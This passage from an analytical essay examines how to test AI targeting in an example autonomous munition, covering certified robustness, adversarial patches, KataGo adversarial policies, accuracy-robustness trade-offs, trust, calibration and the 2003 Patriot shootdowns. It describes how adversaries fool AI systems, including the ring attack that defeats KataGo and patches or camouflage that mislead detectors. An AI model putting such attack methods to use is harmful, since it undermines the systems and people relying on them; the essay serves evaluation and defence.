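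A high score also applies only to the type of change tested. *Auto-ART* reports a "multi-norm worst-case gap" averaging 23.5 percentage points across ten models, which appears to mean the drop in score when an attacker can choose among several ways of limiting the change. The figure may be unreliable, because *Auto-ART* gives one of the ten models a robust accuracy of 64.58 per cent, whereas Croce and colleagues list it at 60.73. Some drop is still plausible, since a network trained against faint changes to every pixel has not been trained against large changes to a few.

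A network trained to resist attacks can do worse in fog than an ordinary one. Croce and colleagues tested an ordinary network and three attack-trained ones on 1,000 images with the heaviest artificial fog. The ordinary network classified about 74.4 per cent of them correctly, and the others about 38.8, 22.0 and 31.1 per cent. Averaged over all types of corruption, however, attack training does help on CIFAR-10. An army that bought a detector for its attack score could therefore get one that handles several kinds of image damage well but fog badly.

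None of these figures transfer to the example munition. The benchmark's networks give one label to a whole picture, and the object usually fills much of it, while the munition's detector has to find a small vehicle in a large scene. In the standard attack, any wrong label also counts as a success, whether the error is missing a tank or mistaking a bus for a target.

### Certified bounds

A certificate avoids the weakness of attack scores by proving that no change up to a certain size can alter the answer. Randomized smoothing is a common way to obtain one. The software makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, has the network label them all, and gives the most common label as its answer.

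Let s be the standard deviation of the noise and p the lowest probability with which a noisy copy receives the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the answer stays the same for any change with a total size below

radius = s × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If s is 0.5 and p is 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and the radius is 1.16.

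The proof works because adding noise to an image and to a slightly altered version of it produces overlapping sets of noisy pictures. A change of size r can lower the probability of the leading label, but not below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/s). With the same s and p, the probability after a change of size 1 is still at least 63 per cent. At size 1.16 this minimum falls to 50 per cent, and beyond that another label might become more probable.

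Software has to estimate p by sampling, so the certificate has a confidence level. As with failure-free flights, 299 noisy copies that all receive the same label show with 95 per cent confidence that p is at least 0.99, but a computer can label the copies in seconds.

The radius is small in practical terms. Turning one pixel from black to white changes three colour values by 1 each, for a total change of √3, or 1.73, which is larger than the radius and so isn't covered by the certificate. A painted patch ten pixels square could produce a change of 17.3, about fifteen times the radius. To certify a change that large with the same p, the software would need noise with a standard deviation of more than 7, which would make the picture unrecognisable because colour values run only from 0 to 1.

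If the change is spread evenly over a colour image 224 pixels square, a common size for ImageNet, the certificate covers less than one step in 255 for each colour value. Cohen and colleagues certified the correct label for 49 per cent of ImageNet images at an even smaller radius of 0.5.

A certificate also guarantees only that the label won't change, so the software can certify a wrong label, such as "tank" for a combine harvester. Testers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of cases in which the label is correct and the certified radius is large enough. Apart from a small chance of sampling error, this is a lower bound on robust accuracy. If a smoothed detector has a certified accuracy of 40 per cent and an accuracy of 65 per cent under the best known attack, its true robust accuracy is between 40 and 65 per cent.

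Mathematical proofs about weapons in general have the same limits. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems recommends formal verification, or proving that software meets a written specification, but warns that the method can become too demanding for very large systems and may not suit complex interactions with the physical world. For the munition, engineers could probably prove that the software never orders a strike when its calculated position for the vehicle is outside the rectangle, but not that the calculated position is right.

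### Tests on real objects

Altering stored images is cheaper than altering real vehicles, and Brown and colleagues accept that many testers will do so. But they note that a change in the data may be hard to relate to anything in the world, and they recommend testing real changes where possible.

Physical tests need a control. If a painted panel hides a vehicle from the detector, the pattern may be responsible, or the panel may cover the part of the vehicle that the detector relies on. Testers can separate these explanations by repeating the trial with a plain panel of the same size. They also have to measure the change in a practical unit, such as the share of the vehicle covered or the minutes a crew needs to put the disguise on.

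DARPA's programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) funded shared tools to make such tests easier. One result was APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in public places, taken from different distances and angles and in different light. The APRICOT paper found that it was much harder to make patches work in these uncontrolled settings, but that some still caused detectors to report the objects they were designed to imitate.

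A later DARPA programme, SABER, is based on the concern that testing conditions are still too clean. Lifeboat Foundation's *SABER Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness* (2025) states that researchers typically test attacks under "relatively pristine control". Such tests can overstate or understate a system's vulnerability. Dust and vibration may spoil an enemy's carefully designed pattern, but they also weaken the detector, so an ordinary net might be enough to hide a tank.

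Weapons used in war face real opponents, but there is seldom a usable count of how often those opponents fool them. In Ukraine, both armies have used wooden and inflatable decoys, and some drones use machine vision to keep following a target after jamming has cut the link to the pilot. A video of a drone hitting a dummy rocket launcher doesn't show how many other drones ignored dummies. Viewers also usually can't tell whether the software or the pilot chose the dummy. If the decoy fooled the pilot and the software then followed it perfectly, the strike isn't evidence of a weakness in the software.

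Armies also choose which videos to publish, and they have good reasons to hide their failures. A useful field record would include every launch, whether or not the drone hit anything, along with the jamming, decoys and weather at the time.

### Adversarial testing in the Pentagon's guidebook

The September 2025 guidebook has a short chapter on adversarial testing, in which testers use simulated enemy forces and hostile AI to look for a system's weaknesses. It recommends that testers attack the system repeatedly and by varied means, changing their methods as they learn about it. It also recommends realistic scenarios in which the simulated enemy behaves as a real one might. Finally, testers should check each layer of the system's defences and analyse what a successful attack would do to the mission.

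Applied to the munition, this would mean testing the whole system, not just showing its detector altered pictures. One team might jam satellite navigation while another moves vehicles under cover, and the testers would record whether the munition struck, what it struck, and whether any safeguard stopped it. An error in its estimated position might not matter, for example, if the munition detected the jamming and disarmed itself.

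According to the chapter, the main weakness of this kind of testing is that testers have to make assumptions about the enemy that may be wrong. Other drawbacks it lists are the cost of people and equipment and the wear on systems from repeated attacks.

It gives no formula for robustness, no number of trials and no pass mark. The only technical paper it recommends is about tests for self-driving cars. The chapter on model metrics partly fills the gap by telling officials to record, before deployment, how much risk and what range of behaviour they will accept. A buyer could use that record to set a minimum success rate against each countermeasure and a separate limit on wrong strikes.

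Continually adapting the attacks, as advised, creates a statistical problem. If testers modify a disguise after every few flights and pool the results, the pooled success rate doesn't apply to any particular disguise. It is better to search for the most harmful countermeasures first, using simulations and some real flights, and then fix those countermeasures and the number of trials before counting any results.

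### Three countermeasures against the munition

Suppose the munition's testers finish such a search and choose three countermeasures. They fly 200 trials against each, in open country with ordinary crews, and count a trial as a success if the munition strikes only the target vehicle.

| Countermeasure | Successes in 200 trials | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming of satellite navigation | 162 | 81% | 75–86% |
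| Decoys | 144 | 72% | 65–78% |
| Camouflage | 110 | 55% | 48–62% |

The average success rate against the three countermeasures is 69 per cent, but this is a sensible forecast only if the enemy uses them equally often. An enemy who knows that camouflage works best will use it, so the testers should report the minimum success rate, which is 55 per cent against camouflage, with an interval of 48 to 62. If the munition succeeds in 94 per cent of flights on the same range without countermeasures, camouflage defeats it in about 41 per cent of the flights that would otherwise have succeeded.

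The lowest of several test results tends to understate true performance, because bad luck may have helped make it the lowest. The effect is small here, since the camouflage result is 17 points below the decoy result. If the three results had been 57, 56 and 55 per cent, the testers would have needed new trials of the apparent worst condition to get a fair estimate.

The interval covers only chance variation in flights against this camouflage, on this range. It does not account for a fourth countermeasure that nobody thought of. The munition's true worst-case success rate could be 20 per cent, and 600 well-run trials would not reveal it.

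Even against these three countermeasures, 55 per cent may be too optimistic, because the enemy can choose a countermeasure to suit each vehicle. Camouflage may work best for vehicles near trees, and decoys for those in the open. Robust accuracy counts the worst result in each case, but the testers can't observe that directly, since a munition that has flown against camouflage can't repeat the flight against decoys. From the three success rates, they can conclude only that robust accuracy is between 8 and 55 per cent. It would be 8 per cent if no two countermeasures defeated the munition in the same situation, and 55 per cent if camouflage defeated it wherever either of the others did. Replaying recorded flights through the detector with different disguises added would narrow the range, but only for the detector.

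The enemy can also combine methods. If jamming and camouflage each reduced the success rate by the same proportion when used together as when used alone, the munition would succeed in about 47 per cent of flights. The rate could be lower, because a munition that has lost track of its position may spend longer searching and meet more objects that it mistakes for targets.

The success rates also don't show what happened in the failures. Suppose that in 88 of the 90 failures against camouflage the munition found nothing and disarmed itself, and in the other two it struck a lorry. Suppose also that 12 of the 38 failures under jamming were strikes on vehicles outside the search rectangle. Camouflage would then protect tanks best, but jamming would be more dangerous to a driver on a road outside the rectangle, even though the munition has its highest success rate under jamming.

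## Whether reliability and robustness are separate requirements

In testing, the example munition succeeded in 94 per cent of flights without countermeasures and in 55 per cent of flights against the strongest countermeasure the testers tried. A buyer could write a separate requirement into the contract for each figure. But if enemy interference is just another cause of failure, a single reliability requirement should already cover it.

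### The argument for one requirement

The argument has three premises:

- Reliability is how consistently a weapon functions as intended in its conditions of use.
- A weapon's conditions of use are those of war, which include an opponent who hides, jams and deceives.
- A failure is any departure from the intended function, whatever its cause.

A munition fooled by camouflage has therefore failed in its conditions of use, which counts against its reliability just as a flat battery would. On this view, robustness helps make a weapon reliable, and a buyer does not need to ask for it separately.

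Some reliability engineers treat robustness as part of reliability. CSIAC, a US defence information centre, defines reliability in its introduction to a webinar on military AI as a system's ability to complete a specific mission without failure. It lists poor model robustness and adversarial attacks among the causes of mission failure, along with problems with data and with how people and machines work together. It calls these failures new and less well understood, but proposes a single tool for assessing all of them as reliability risks.

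The first version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, issued in November 2012, also grouped the causes of failure together. Its list, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, included human error, malfunctions and software coding errors alongside enemy cyber attacks, jamming, spoofing, decoys and "other enemy countermeasures or actions". This supports the third premise, but it doesn't show that one test or one number can cover all these causes. The directive also had a narrower aim than reliability, which was to minimise failures that could lead to unintended engagements. Camouflage that only made a munition miss every tank would make the munition useless but would mostly fall outside that aim.

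Browne and Bailey come close to the same position. They propose five criteria for judging whether a military AI system is ready. One of these, "justified confidence", covers reliable performance in expected conditions, in edge cases and against adversaries. However, this criterion concerns whether testers have gathered enough evidence, and that evidence can be about two different properties. The ICRC's remark that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in armed conflict fits the argument better.

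The argument also has practical appeal. If a munition hits a lorry, the driver's family will hardly care whether dust or a decoy caused the error. Investigators may not be able to tell the causes apart either. If a system fails to detect a tank under a net in haze, the cause could be the net, the haze or both.

The three premises establish that interference causes unreliability. To show that one requirement is enough, the argument needs a fourth premise, that testers can assign interference a frequency, as they can for haze, and so include it in a reliability figure.

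### An average and a worst case

Reliability over an operational profile is the average success rate, weighted by how often each condition occurs. The worst-case rate is the lowest success rate in any condition, however rare. Suppose a munition succeeds 94 per cent of the time in ordinary weather but always fails in freezing fog, which occurs on one day in a hundred. The fog lowers the average by about one percentage point, to 93 per cent, and the worst-case rate to zero.

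The same difference appears in the way developers train software. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, compare two goals. Ordinary training tries to reduce the expected loss,

E[L(x, y)],

where x is an input such as a picture, y is its correct label, L measures how wrong the output is, and E is the average over all cases. Robust training tries to reduce

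E[max L(x + d, y)],

where the maximum is over every change d that the threat model allows. Like robust accuracy, this is an average of worst cases, so a detector can score well on it and still miss a few vehicles every time.

Interference chosen by an adversary can do far more damage than random interference of the same kind. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) removed some of the legal moves available to programs that had learned games by playing against themselves. In a family of simplified poker games, an adversary trained to choose which moves to remove had 2.2 times the effect of random removal in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times the effect in one with 5,531. These are small games, but the results suggest that tests with random faults become a poorer guide to the effect of an intelligent opponent as the task becomes more complex.

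### The share of contested engagements

Let q be the share of engagements in which the enemy uses the strongest countermeasure the testers tried. The munition's overall reliability is then

0.94(1 − q) + 0.55q = 0.94 − 0.39q.

| Share of engagements contested | Overall reliability |
|---|---|
| None | 94% |
| One in ten | 90% |
| Half | 75% |
| All | 55% |

The munition meets a contract requirement of 90 per cent as long as the enemy contests no more than about one engagement in ten.

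An army can estimate the share of hazy days from weather records, but the enemy sets q and can change it. Records from earlier battles show only what the enemy did before learning how to defeat the munition. The fourth premise therefore fails unless the army has reason to think q will stay the same.

An enemy may camouflage only some of its vehicles because nets and paint cost money, crews get tired of putting them on, or it hasn't found out which pattern works. But it will probably start with the most valuable vehicles. If it camouflages one vehicle in ten and those are the command vehicles, the munition will succeed in 90 per cent of its attacks overall but hit only 55 per cent of the command vehicles it attacks.

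A single average can also lead a buyer to choose the worse weapon. Suppose the manufacturer offers a new version that succeeds in 96 per cent of uncontested flights but only 40 per cent of contested ones. With q at one in ten, the new version scores 90.4 per cent and the old one 90.1, so a buyer who looks only at the average will choose the new one. If the enemy then contests half of all engagements, the new version will succeed 68 per cent of the time, compared with about 75 per cent for the old one.

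### Four combinations

If a weapon can have either property without the other, one requirement can't stand in for both. Suppose the contract calls a munition reliable if it succeeds in at least 90 per cent of flights without countermeasures, and robust if the strongest countermeasure tried lowers that rate by no more than ten percentage points. Four munitions, three of them new inventions, show the possible results:

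| Munition | Without countermeasures | Strongest countermeasure tried | Reliable? | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved version | 94% | 88% | Yes | Yes |
| Early prototype | 60% | 25% | No | No |
| The example munition | 94% | 55% | Yes | No |
| Version with a bad fuse | 70% | 66% | No | Yes |

The last munition has a good detector, but its fuse fails on about one dive in four. Camouflage makes little difference to its success rate because the fuse fails just as often against a camouflaged tank as against any other. No army would want this weapon, but its developers would need to know to fix the fuse rather than the detector.

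This fourth combination is possible only because the contract defines robustness by the size of the drop, not by a fixed minimum. If the contract instead required success in at least 80 per cent of flights whatever the enemy did, any weapon that met this requirement would also succeed in at least 80 per cent of flights without countermeasures, because using none is one of the enemy's options. Meeting the robustness requirement would then guarantee at least 80 per cent reliability, but a weapon could still be reliable without being robust.

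An army could then use a single requirement, though not the one that the argument above recommends. It would be a minimum success rate against every countermeasure the enemy might use, set high enough to serve for uncontested flights too. Testers can establish a weapon's uncontested success rate, but they can't confirm that it meets this minimum, because its score against known attacks is only an upper limit on its score against the worst attack the enemy might use.

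### KataGo

Researchers have studied the third combination, reliable but not robust, most closely in KataGo, a free program published in 2019 that plays Go. In this board game, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and it searches ahead before each move. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of continuations the program examines. At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

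In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs to beat the Go program KataGo. These attackers could only place stones or pass, like any player. During training, they played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query its network about any position, but they couldn't see its weights.

The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, ending the game while the computer scoring rules favoured the attacker. The attacker won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. After the researchers limited when KataGo could pass, the same attacker lost all 1,000 games.

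They then trained a new attacker, using about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, when a single move can take more than an hour on a powerful home computer, it still won 72 per cent of 50 games.

The attacker plays Go badly enough that human amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo only by exploiting one weakness, which KataGo doesn't detect in time. For most of a losing game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent, and often the estimate drops sharply only one move before the attacker captures the ring.

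Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo for about three years, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited these weaknesses. A reliability figure based on those years would have been excellent, and correct for the games people were playing, because almost no opponents were trying to exploit the program's weaknesses. After the attack became known, human players used it against several leading programs. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned it from the game records and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

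KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions with such rings. Even without search, the network they released the following May beat the original attacker in 94.1 per cent of 2,000 games, according to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the defended networks, and it won 47 per cent of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

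Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. In one, they alternately trained attackers and defenders for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's usual convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the convolutional design was causing the weakness.

| Defence | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
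|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% |
| None | 10 million | 72% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

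The attackers differ from row to row, so the table doesn't rank the defences. The 91 per cent came from a new trick in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and the other attackers in the table all used some form of the ring.

The defences made attacks harder. The attacker that won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits won 4 per cent at 4,096 visits. But the attacker had needed less than 5 per cent of the computing that went into the defended program. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computing. In their nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to stop them.

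A buyer who tests a system only against known countermeasures may overestimate its robustness. KataGo's May 2023 network would have passed a test against the original attacker, but it lost almost half its games to a retrained attacker that used the same basic strategy.

The attackers practised for as long as they liked against an exact copy of their opponent. An enemy at war could seldom do this, because it would first have to capture a munition or obtain its software. The original ring attacker won only 6.1 and 3.5 per cent of games against two other strong Go programs that it had never practised on. However, a tank crew has many more ways to interfere than the very few that Go's rules allow an attacker.

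### Whether robustness costs accuracy

If developers could make a detector robust without losing ordinary accuracy, they would have little reason not to. Tseng and colleagues argue that Go has no fundamental trade-off between the two, because every game is already a contest with an opponent. But they devoted 18 per cent of their defender's training games to the attacker and accepted that the defender's ordinary play might suffer. KataGo's developers used far fewer such games to protect its normal strength.

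Tsipras and colleagues used an invented dataset to prove that the two goals can conflict for classifiers. Each case is labelled +1 or −1. One strong clue matches the label 95 per cent of the time. Each case also has many weak clues, each a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average slightly on the label's side of zero.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak clues, each averaging 0.03 towards the correct side of zero. Their mean has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it is on the correct side about 99.9 per cent of the time, and a classifier that uses it is almost always right. But if an opponent shifts every weak clue by 0.06 towards the wrong side, a tiny amount compared with each clue's natural variation, the mean crosses zero and the classifier is almost always wrong. The same shift can't turn the strong clue from +1 into −1, so a classifier that uses only the strong clue is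 right 95 per cent of the time with or without the attack.

No classifier can achieve the highest possible accuracy both on unaltered cases and under attack. One that is 99 per cent accurate on unaltered cases is wrong in only 1 per cent of them. The strong clue is misleading in 5 per cent, so the classifier must get at least four-fifths of those right by following the weak clues instead. The opponent can shift the weak clues to make a case with a correct strong clue look like one of these, and the classifier will then reject the strong clue at least four times in five. Its accuracy under attack is therefore at most 19 per cent. For a classifier that is 96 per cent accurate on unaltered cases, the limit is 76 per cent.

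In this invented world, a buyer could not get both 99 per cent accuracy without an attack and 90 per cent with one, however much data the developers collected. The proof doesn't show that pictures of armoured vehicles are like this. A detector might also combine a strong clue, such as the outline of the hull, with many weak ones in the image's texture, but someone would have to test that.

Experiments on real images mostly show a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 image classifiers and found that the more accurate ones were generally easier to fool. On one of its fitted curves, raising accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent more than halves the size of the change needed to cause an error. Tsipras and colleagues found that robust training improved ordinary accuracy when there were few training examples, most clearly on handwritten digits,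 but reduced it when there were more. An army with only a few pictures of a new enemy vehicle might therefore lose little accuracy by training for robustness.

Bunzel measured the cost in 2026 by comparing attack-trained networks with ordinary ones of the same or similar design. The average loss of ordinary accuracy depended on the images and the type of attack:

| Images | Permitted change | Average loss of ordinary accuracy |
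|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Total size of 0.5 | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 in any colour value | 7.6 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 in any colour value | 8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 in any colour value | 17.5 points |

No attack-trained network beat its ordinary counterpart by more than 0.4 points. About half the comparisons used a related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. Excluding those comparisons, the average losses range from 4 to 14 points. The loss also seems to be shrinking, since the average ordinary accuracy of attack-trained networks on ImageNet rose from 62.6 per cent for those published in 2019 to 77.4 per cent for those from 2024.

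Developers can choose how much ordinary accuracy to give up. A widely used training method called TRADES, which *SORA* (2026) describes, minimises

ordinary loss + β × (the largest change in the output that an attack can cause).

A larger β puts more weight on robustness. *SORA* uses 6 for CIFAR-10. If a contract gives only one blended reliability figure, the manufacturer has to choose β by guessing how often the enemy will interfere.

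Recent papers don't agree on whether the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack is unavoidable. *FrameShield* (2025), on detecting unusual events in video, calls it "intrinsic to robust optimization in general", though no one has proved this for real images. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), giving more weight to unaltered images during training raised a large network's ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.2 to 94.6 per cent and lowered its accuracy under the strongest attack from 48.3 to 46.6. With a smaller network, the same adjustment improved both figures, by 0.7 and 1.4 points. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) lists several ways to reduce the trade-off, including training on extra unlabelled data and giving more weight to examples the network gets wrong.

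For now, a buyer should expect attack training to reduce ordinary accuracy, and should ask the manufacturer by how much. The loss for a military detector could be quite different from the figures for these public image collections.

### A reliability figure for each threat model

Supporters of a single requirement can accept all this and still reply that a reliability figure always applies to stated conditions, and that a threat model is one of those conditions. On this view, the munition has four reliability figures, one without countermeasures and one for each countermeasure tried, and testers obtained all four by counting successes in repeated flights. AI researchers already report results this way. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, for example, gives one network's accuracy at five levels of attack, starting with none.

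This reply answers part of the case for two requirements. A list of figures doesn't depend on a guess about q, and it would have kept the buyer from choosing the new version of the munition because of its average. The reply also shows that the two requirements don't differ in the cause of the failure or in how testers count. Whether a failure caused by a decoy is called a reliability failure is only a matter of terminology.

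But the list covers only the countermeasures that somebody put on it. Testers can support the claim "reliability against this net is 55 per cent" with a confidence bound. The claim "reliability is at least 50 per cent against any net that a crew can fit in an hour" also covers nets that nobody has designed yet. Flights against one net can refute this second claim but can't establish it, so somebody has to search for the most effective net.

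KataGo shows why the distinction between reliability and robustness matters, since its good results against the original ring attacker did not carry over to the retrained one. Sofia and colleagues similarly warn that, for defence software, adversaries and unfamiliar conditions can undermine assurance based on testing alone. They want a separate open benchmark for robustness by 2029.

The remaining disagreement is therefore about who chooses the test conditions. For reliability, the army chooses them in advance to match the use it expects, while for robustness, someone playing the enemy chooses them, within agreed limits, to make the weapon fail. A contract can call both results "reliability" if it sets a minimum for each and specifies who chooses the conditions. If it only requires 50 per cent "against camouflage", the manufacturer can pass by testing the munition against an old net of its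 own.

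## Trustworthiness and the evidence for it

Even when a munition meets its contract minimums for both ordinary flights and flights against an opponent, its crew must still decide whether to rely on it in the conditions they face that day. Trust is the crew's willingness to rely on the munition. A munition is trustworthy for a given task if evidence shows that it deserves that reliance. A crew may trust an untested munition because it did well in a sales video, or distrust a thoroughly tested one because another unit's munition once hit the wrong target.

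### Trusting and merely relying

Many philosophers deny that people trust a chair when they rely on it to hold them, or trust the weather when they rely on it not to turn suddenly cold, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*. Much of the debate began with the philosopher Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which says that trusting "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". One of her examples is a stamp collection, which its owner can't guard all the time and must sometimes leave with somebody else. If that person sells the stamps, the owner has a grievance as well as a loss, whereas a lock that rusts through leaves the owner with only the loss.

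Many philosophers after Baier have treated vulnerability to betrayal as the distinguishing feature of trust. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* objects that they misread her by ignoring the words "or at least let down". A neighbour who forgets to water your plants has let you down, but "betrayal" would be a strong word for it.

Neither reading means that a crew can trust the example munition in the full sense, because the munition has made no promise and has no goodwill towards them. If it dives on a tractor, the crew may well feel let down by the developers who said it could recognise tractors or the officials who approved it, rather than by the munition. If those people hid a bad test result, they betrayed the crew.

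Some writers on military AI use a narrower notion of trust that does apply to machines. *Trust but Verify* (Roff and Danks, 2018) describes one type of human trust that depends only on judging how predictable or reliable something is, and so can apply to any artefact. *Trust in AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, similarly defines trust in AI as holding certain expectations of its behaviour, without attributing intentions or morality to it. RUSI adds that better technology alone can't secure this trust, because trust also depends on how armed forces organise, train and lead their people.

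*Principles into Practice*, a British resource on military ethics, argues that transparency helps operators develop "interpersonal trust" in autonomous weapons. Transparency may well help an operator predict what a weapon will do, which gives the operator a better reason to rely on it, but it doesn't show that the weapon has goodwill. For present weapons, trustworthiness can therefore only mean deserving reliance. Governments have mostly avoided the word. McFarland, in *Reconciling Trust and Control* (2022), found that regulatory discussions focused on human control and almost never addressed trusting a system to behave as desired.

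### Three lists of properties

The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems treats trust as something that varies from person to person, and trustworthiness as a feature of the system that testers can measure more objectively. The guidebook, NIST's risk framework and a 2022 vocabulary from ISO and IEC each list what a trustworthy system needs. The vocabulary defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way.

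| Property | NIST | ISO/IEC | Department of Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Yes, paired with validity | Yes | Yes |
| Robustness | Under "valid and reliable" | Yes | Not listed |
| Safety and security | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ease of understanding | Yes | Yes, as transparency | Yes |
| Human control | Not listed separately | Yes | Yes, for when other properties fail |
| Reporting its own problems | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |
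| Privacy | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Fairness | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |

The guidebook leaves robustness off its list even though it has a chapter on adversarial testing. The list may cover robustness under security or under effective performance, which comes first. *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Shipp, Clouse and colleagues, 2020), from a US defence working group, had earlier merged the two requirements. It adopted six "pillars" from the consultancy Deloitte, the first of which is "Robust/Reliable". A buyer of the example munition who judged that pillar met after seeing the 94 per cent figure might never ask for the 55 per cent figure.

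Two of the guidebook's items matter especially for weapons: a system should report problems it can't handle, and people should be able to control it when its other properties fail. None of the lists specifies how much of one property makes up for a lack of another, and some properties conflict. For example, storing an explanation of every choice the munition made would help its developers understand it better, but also any enemy soldiers who found it intact.

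### Reliable and robust, but not trustworthy

Suppose a recognition aid labels vehicles correctly 95 per cent of the time on the range and 90 per cent under the strongest attack tried. It displays every label the same way, whether the confidence score is 0.61 or 0.99. The officer knows that about one label in twenty is wrong on the range, but not which ones to check. If half the errors were among the 10 per cent of labels with the lowest scores, displaying the scores would let the officer catch those errors by checking only those labels.

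A system may also work well at the task it was tested on while its owners use it for another. Suppose a ship's gun can shoot down incoming missiles at sea, even through jamming, and an army borrows it to defend an airfield beside a civilian airport. The trials at sea were sound, but they provide almost no evidence about how the gun would respond to airliners on final approach.

In other cases the users can't tell when to intervene. Suppose the manufacturer also sells a supervised version of the munition, which sends the crew a picture of the vehicle it has selected and strikes unless they cancel within ten seconds. If the picture is too blurred for a person to recognise anything, the crew can cancel the strike but can't tell whether they should.

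### Calibration

A detector is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. To check this, testers group detections by confidence and count the correct ones in each group. With invented figures for 1,000 detections, the result might be:

| Stated confidence | Detections | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 400 | 364 | 91% |
| 80% | 300 | 219 | 73% |
| 70% | 200 | 120 | 60% |
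| 60% | 100 | 47 | 47% |

The detector is well calibrated at 90 per cent and overconfident everywhere else. A common summary is the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share correct, weighted by the number of detections in each group:

0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 13 = 5.8 percentage points.

A low calibration error doesn't make a detector useful. This one is right in 750 of 1,000 cases, so if it had given every detection a confidence of 75 per cent, its calibration error would have been zero, but the crew couldn't have told strong detections from weak ones.

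Calibration, like precision, gets worse where targets are rarer than in the tests. If the test images contained one target vehicle for every nine other objects, and farmland has one for every thousand, detections made with 90 per cent confidence over the farmland will be right only about 8 per cent of the time, even if the detector scores objects just as it did before. Developers can correct the stated confidence if they know roughly how common targets are, but the same correction doesn't work for decoys, because an enemy may design one to get a high score.

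### Accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones

Even good confidence scores help only if people act on them sensibly. Testers can measure this by the share of correct outputs that users accept and the share of wrong outputs they reject. Suppose three crews each review 200 detections from the supervised munition, of which 180 are correct and 20 are wrong.

| Crew | Correct detections accepted (of 180) | Wrong detections rejected (of 20) | Right responses | Wrong strikes |
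|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 180 | 0 | 90% | 20 |
| B | 162 | 12 | 87% | 8 |
| C | 90 | 20 | 55% | 0 |

Crew A accepts everything and gets the most responses right, so judging crews by that score alone would favour a crew that never checks. Crew B loses 18 good targets but prevents 12 wrong strikes, a result most commanders would probably prefer. Crew C prevents every wrong strike but loses half the good targets. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that missile defence operators with little time may blindly trust a system, like crew A, or refuse to trust it, like crew C.

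These rates are hard to measure realistically. Crews who see one wrong detection in ten will keep checking for errors. If only one in a thousand is wrong, they may stop checking, but testers will then need about 20,000 detections to see how each crew handles 20 errors. A questionnaire is easier to run, but it measures the crew's attitude, and people who say they distrust a machine may still accept whatever it proposes when they are tired.

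### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system uses radar and guided missiles to shoot down aircraft and ballistic missiles. In its semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each shot, and in its automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and wrote that the Patriot battalions "operated reliably". Patriot missiles also destroyed two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

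The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. As it descended, the Patriot software classified it as an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, within their rules of engagement. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists several contributing causes. The software's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The battery also had no direct link to its headquarters and had loaded only one of the two sets of identification codes.

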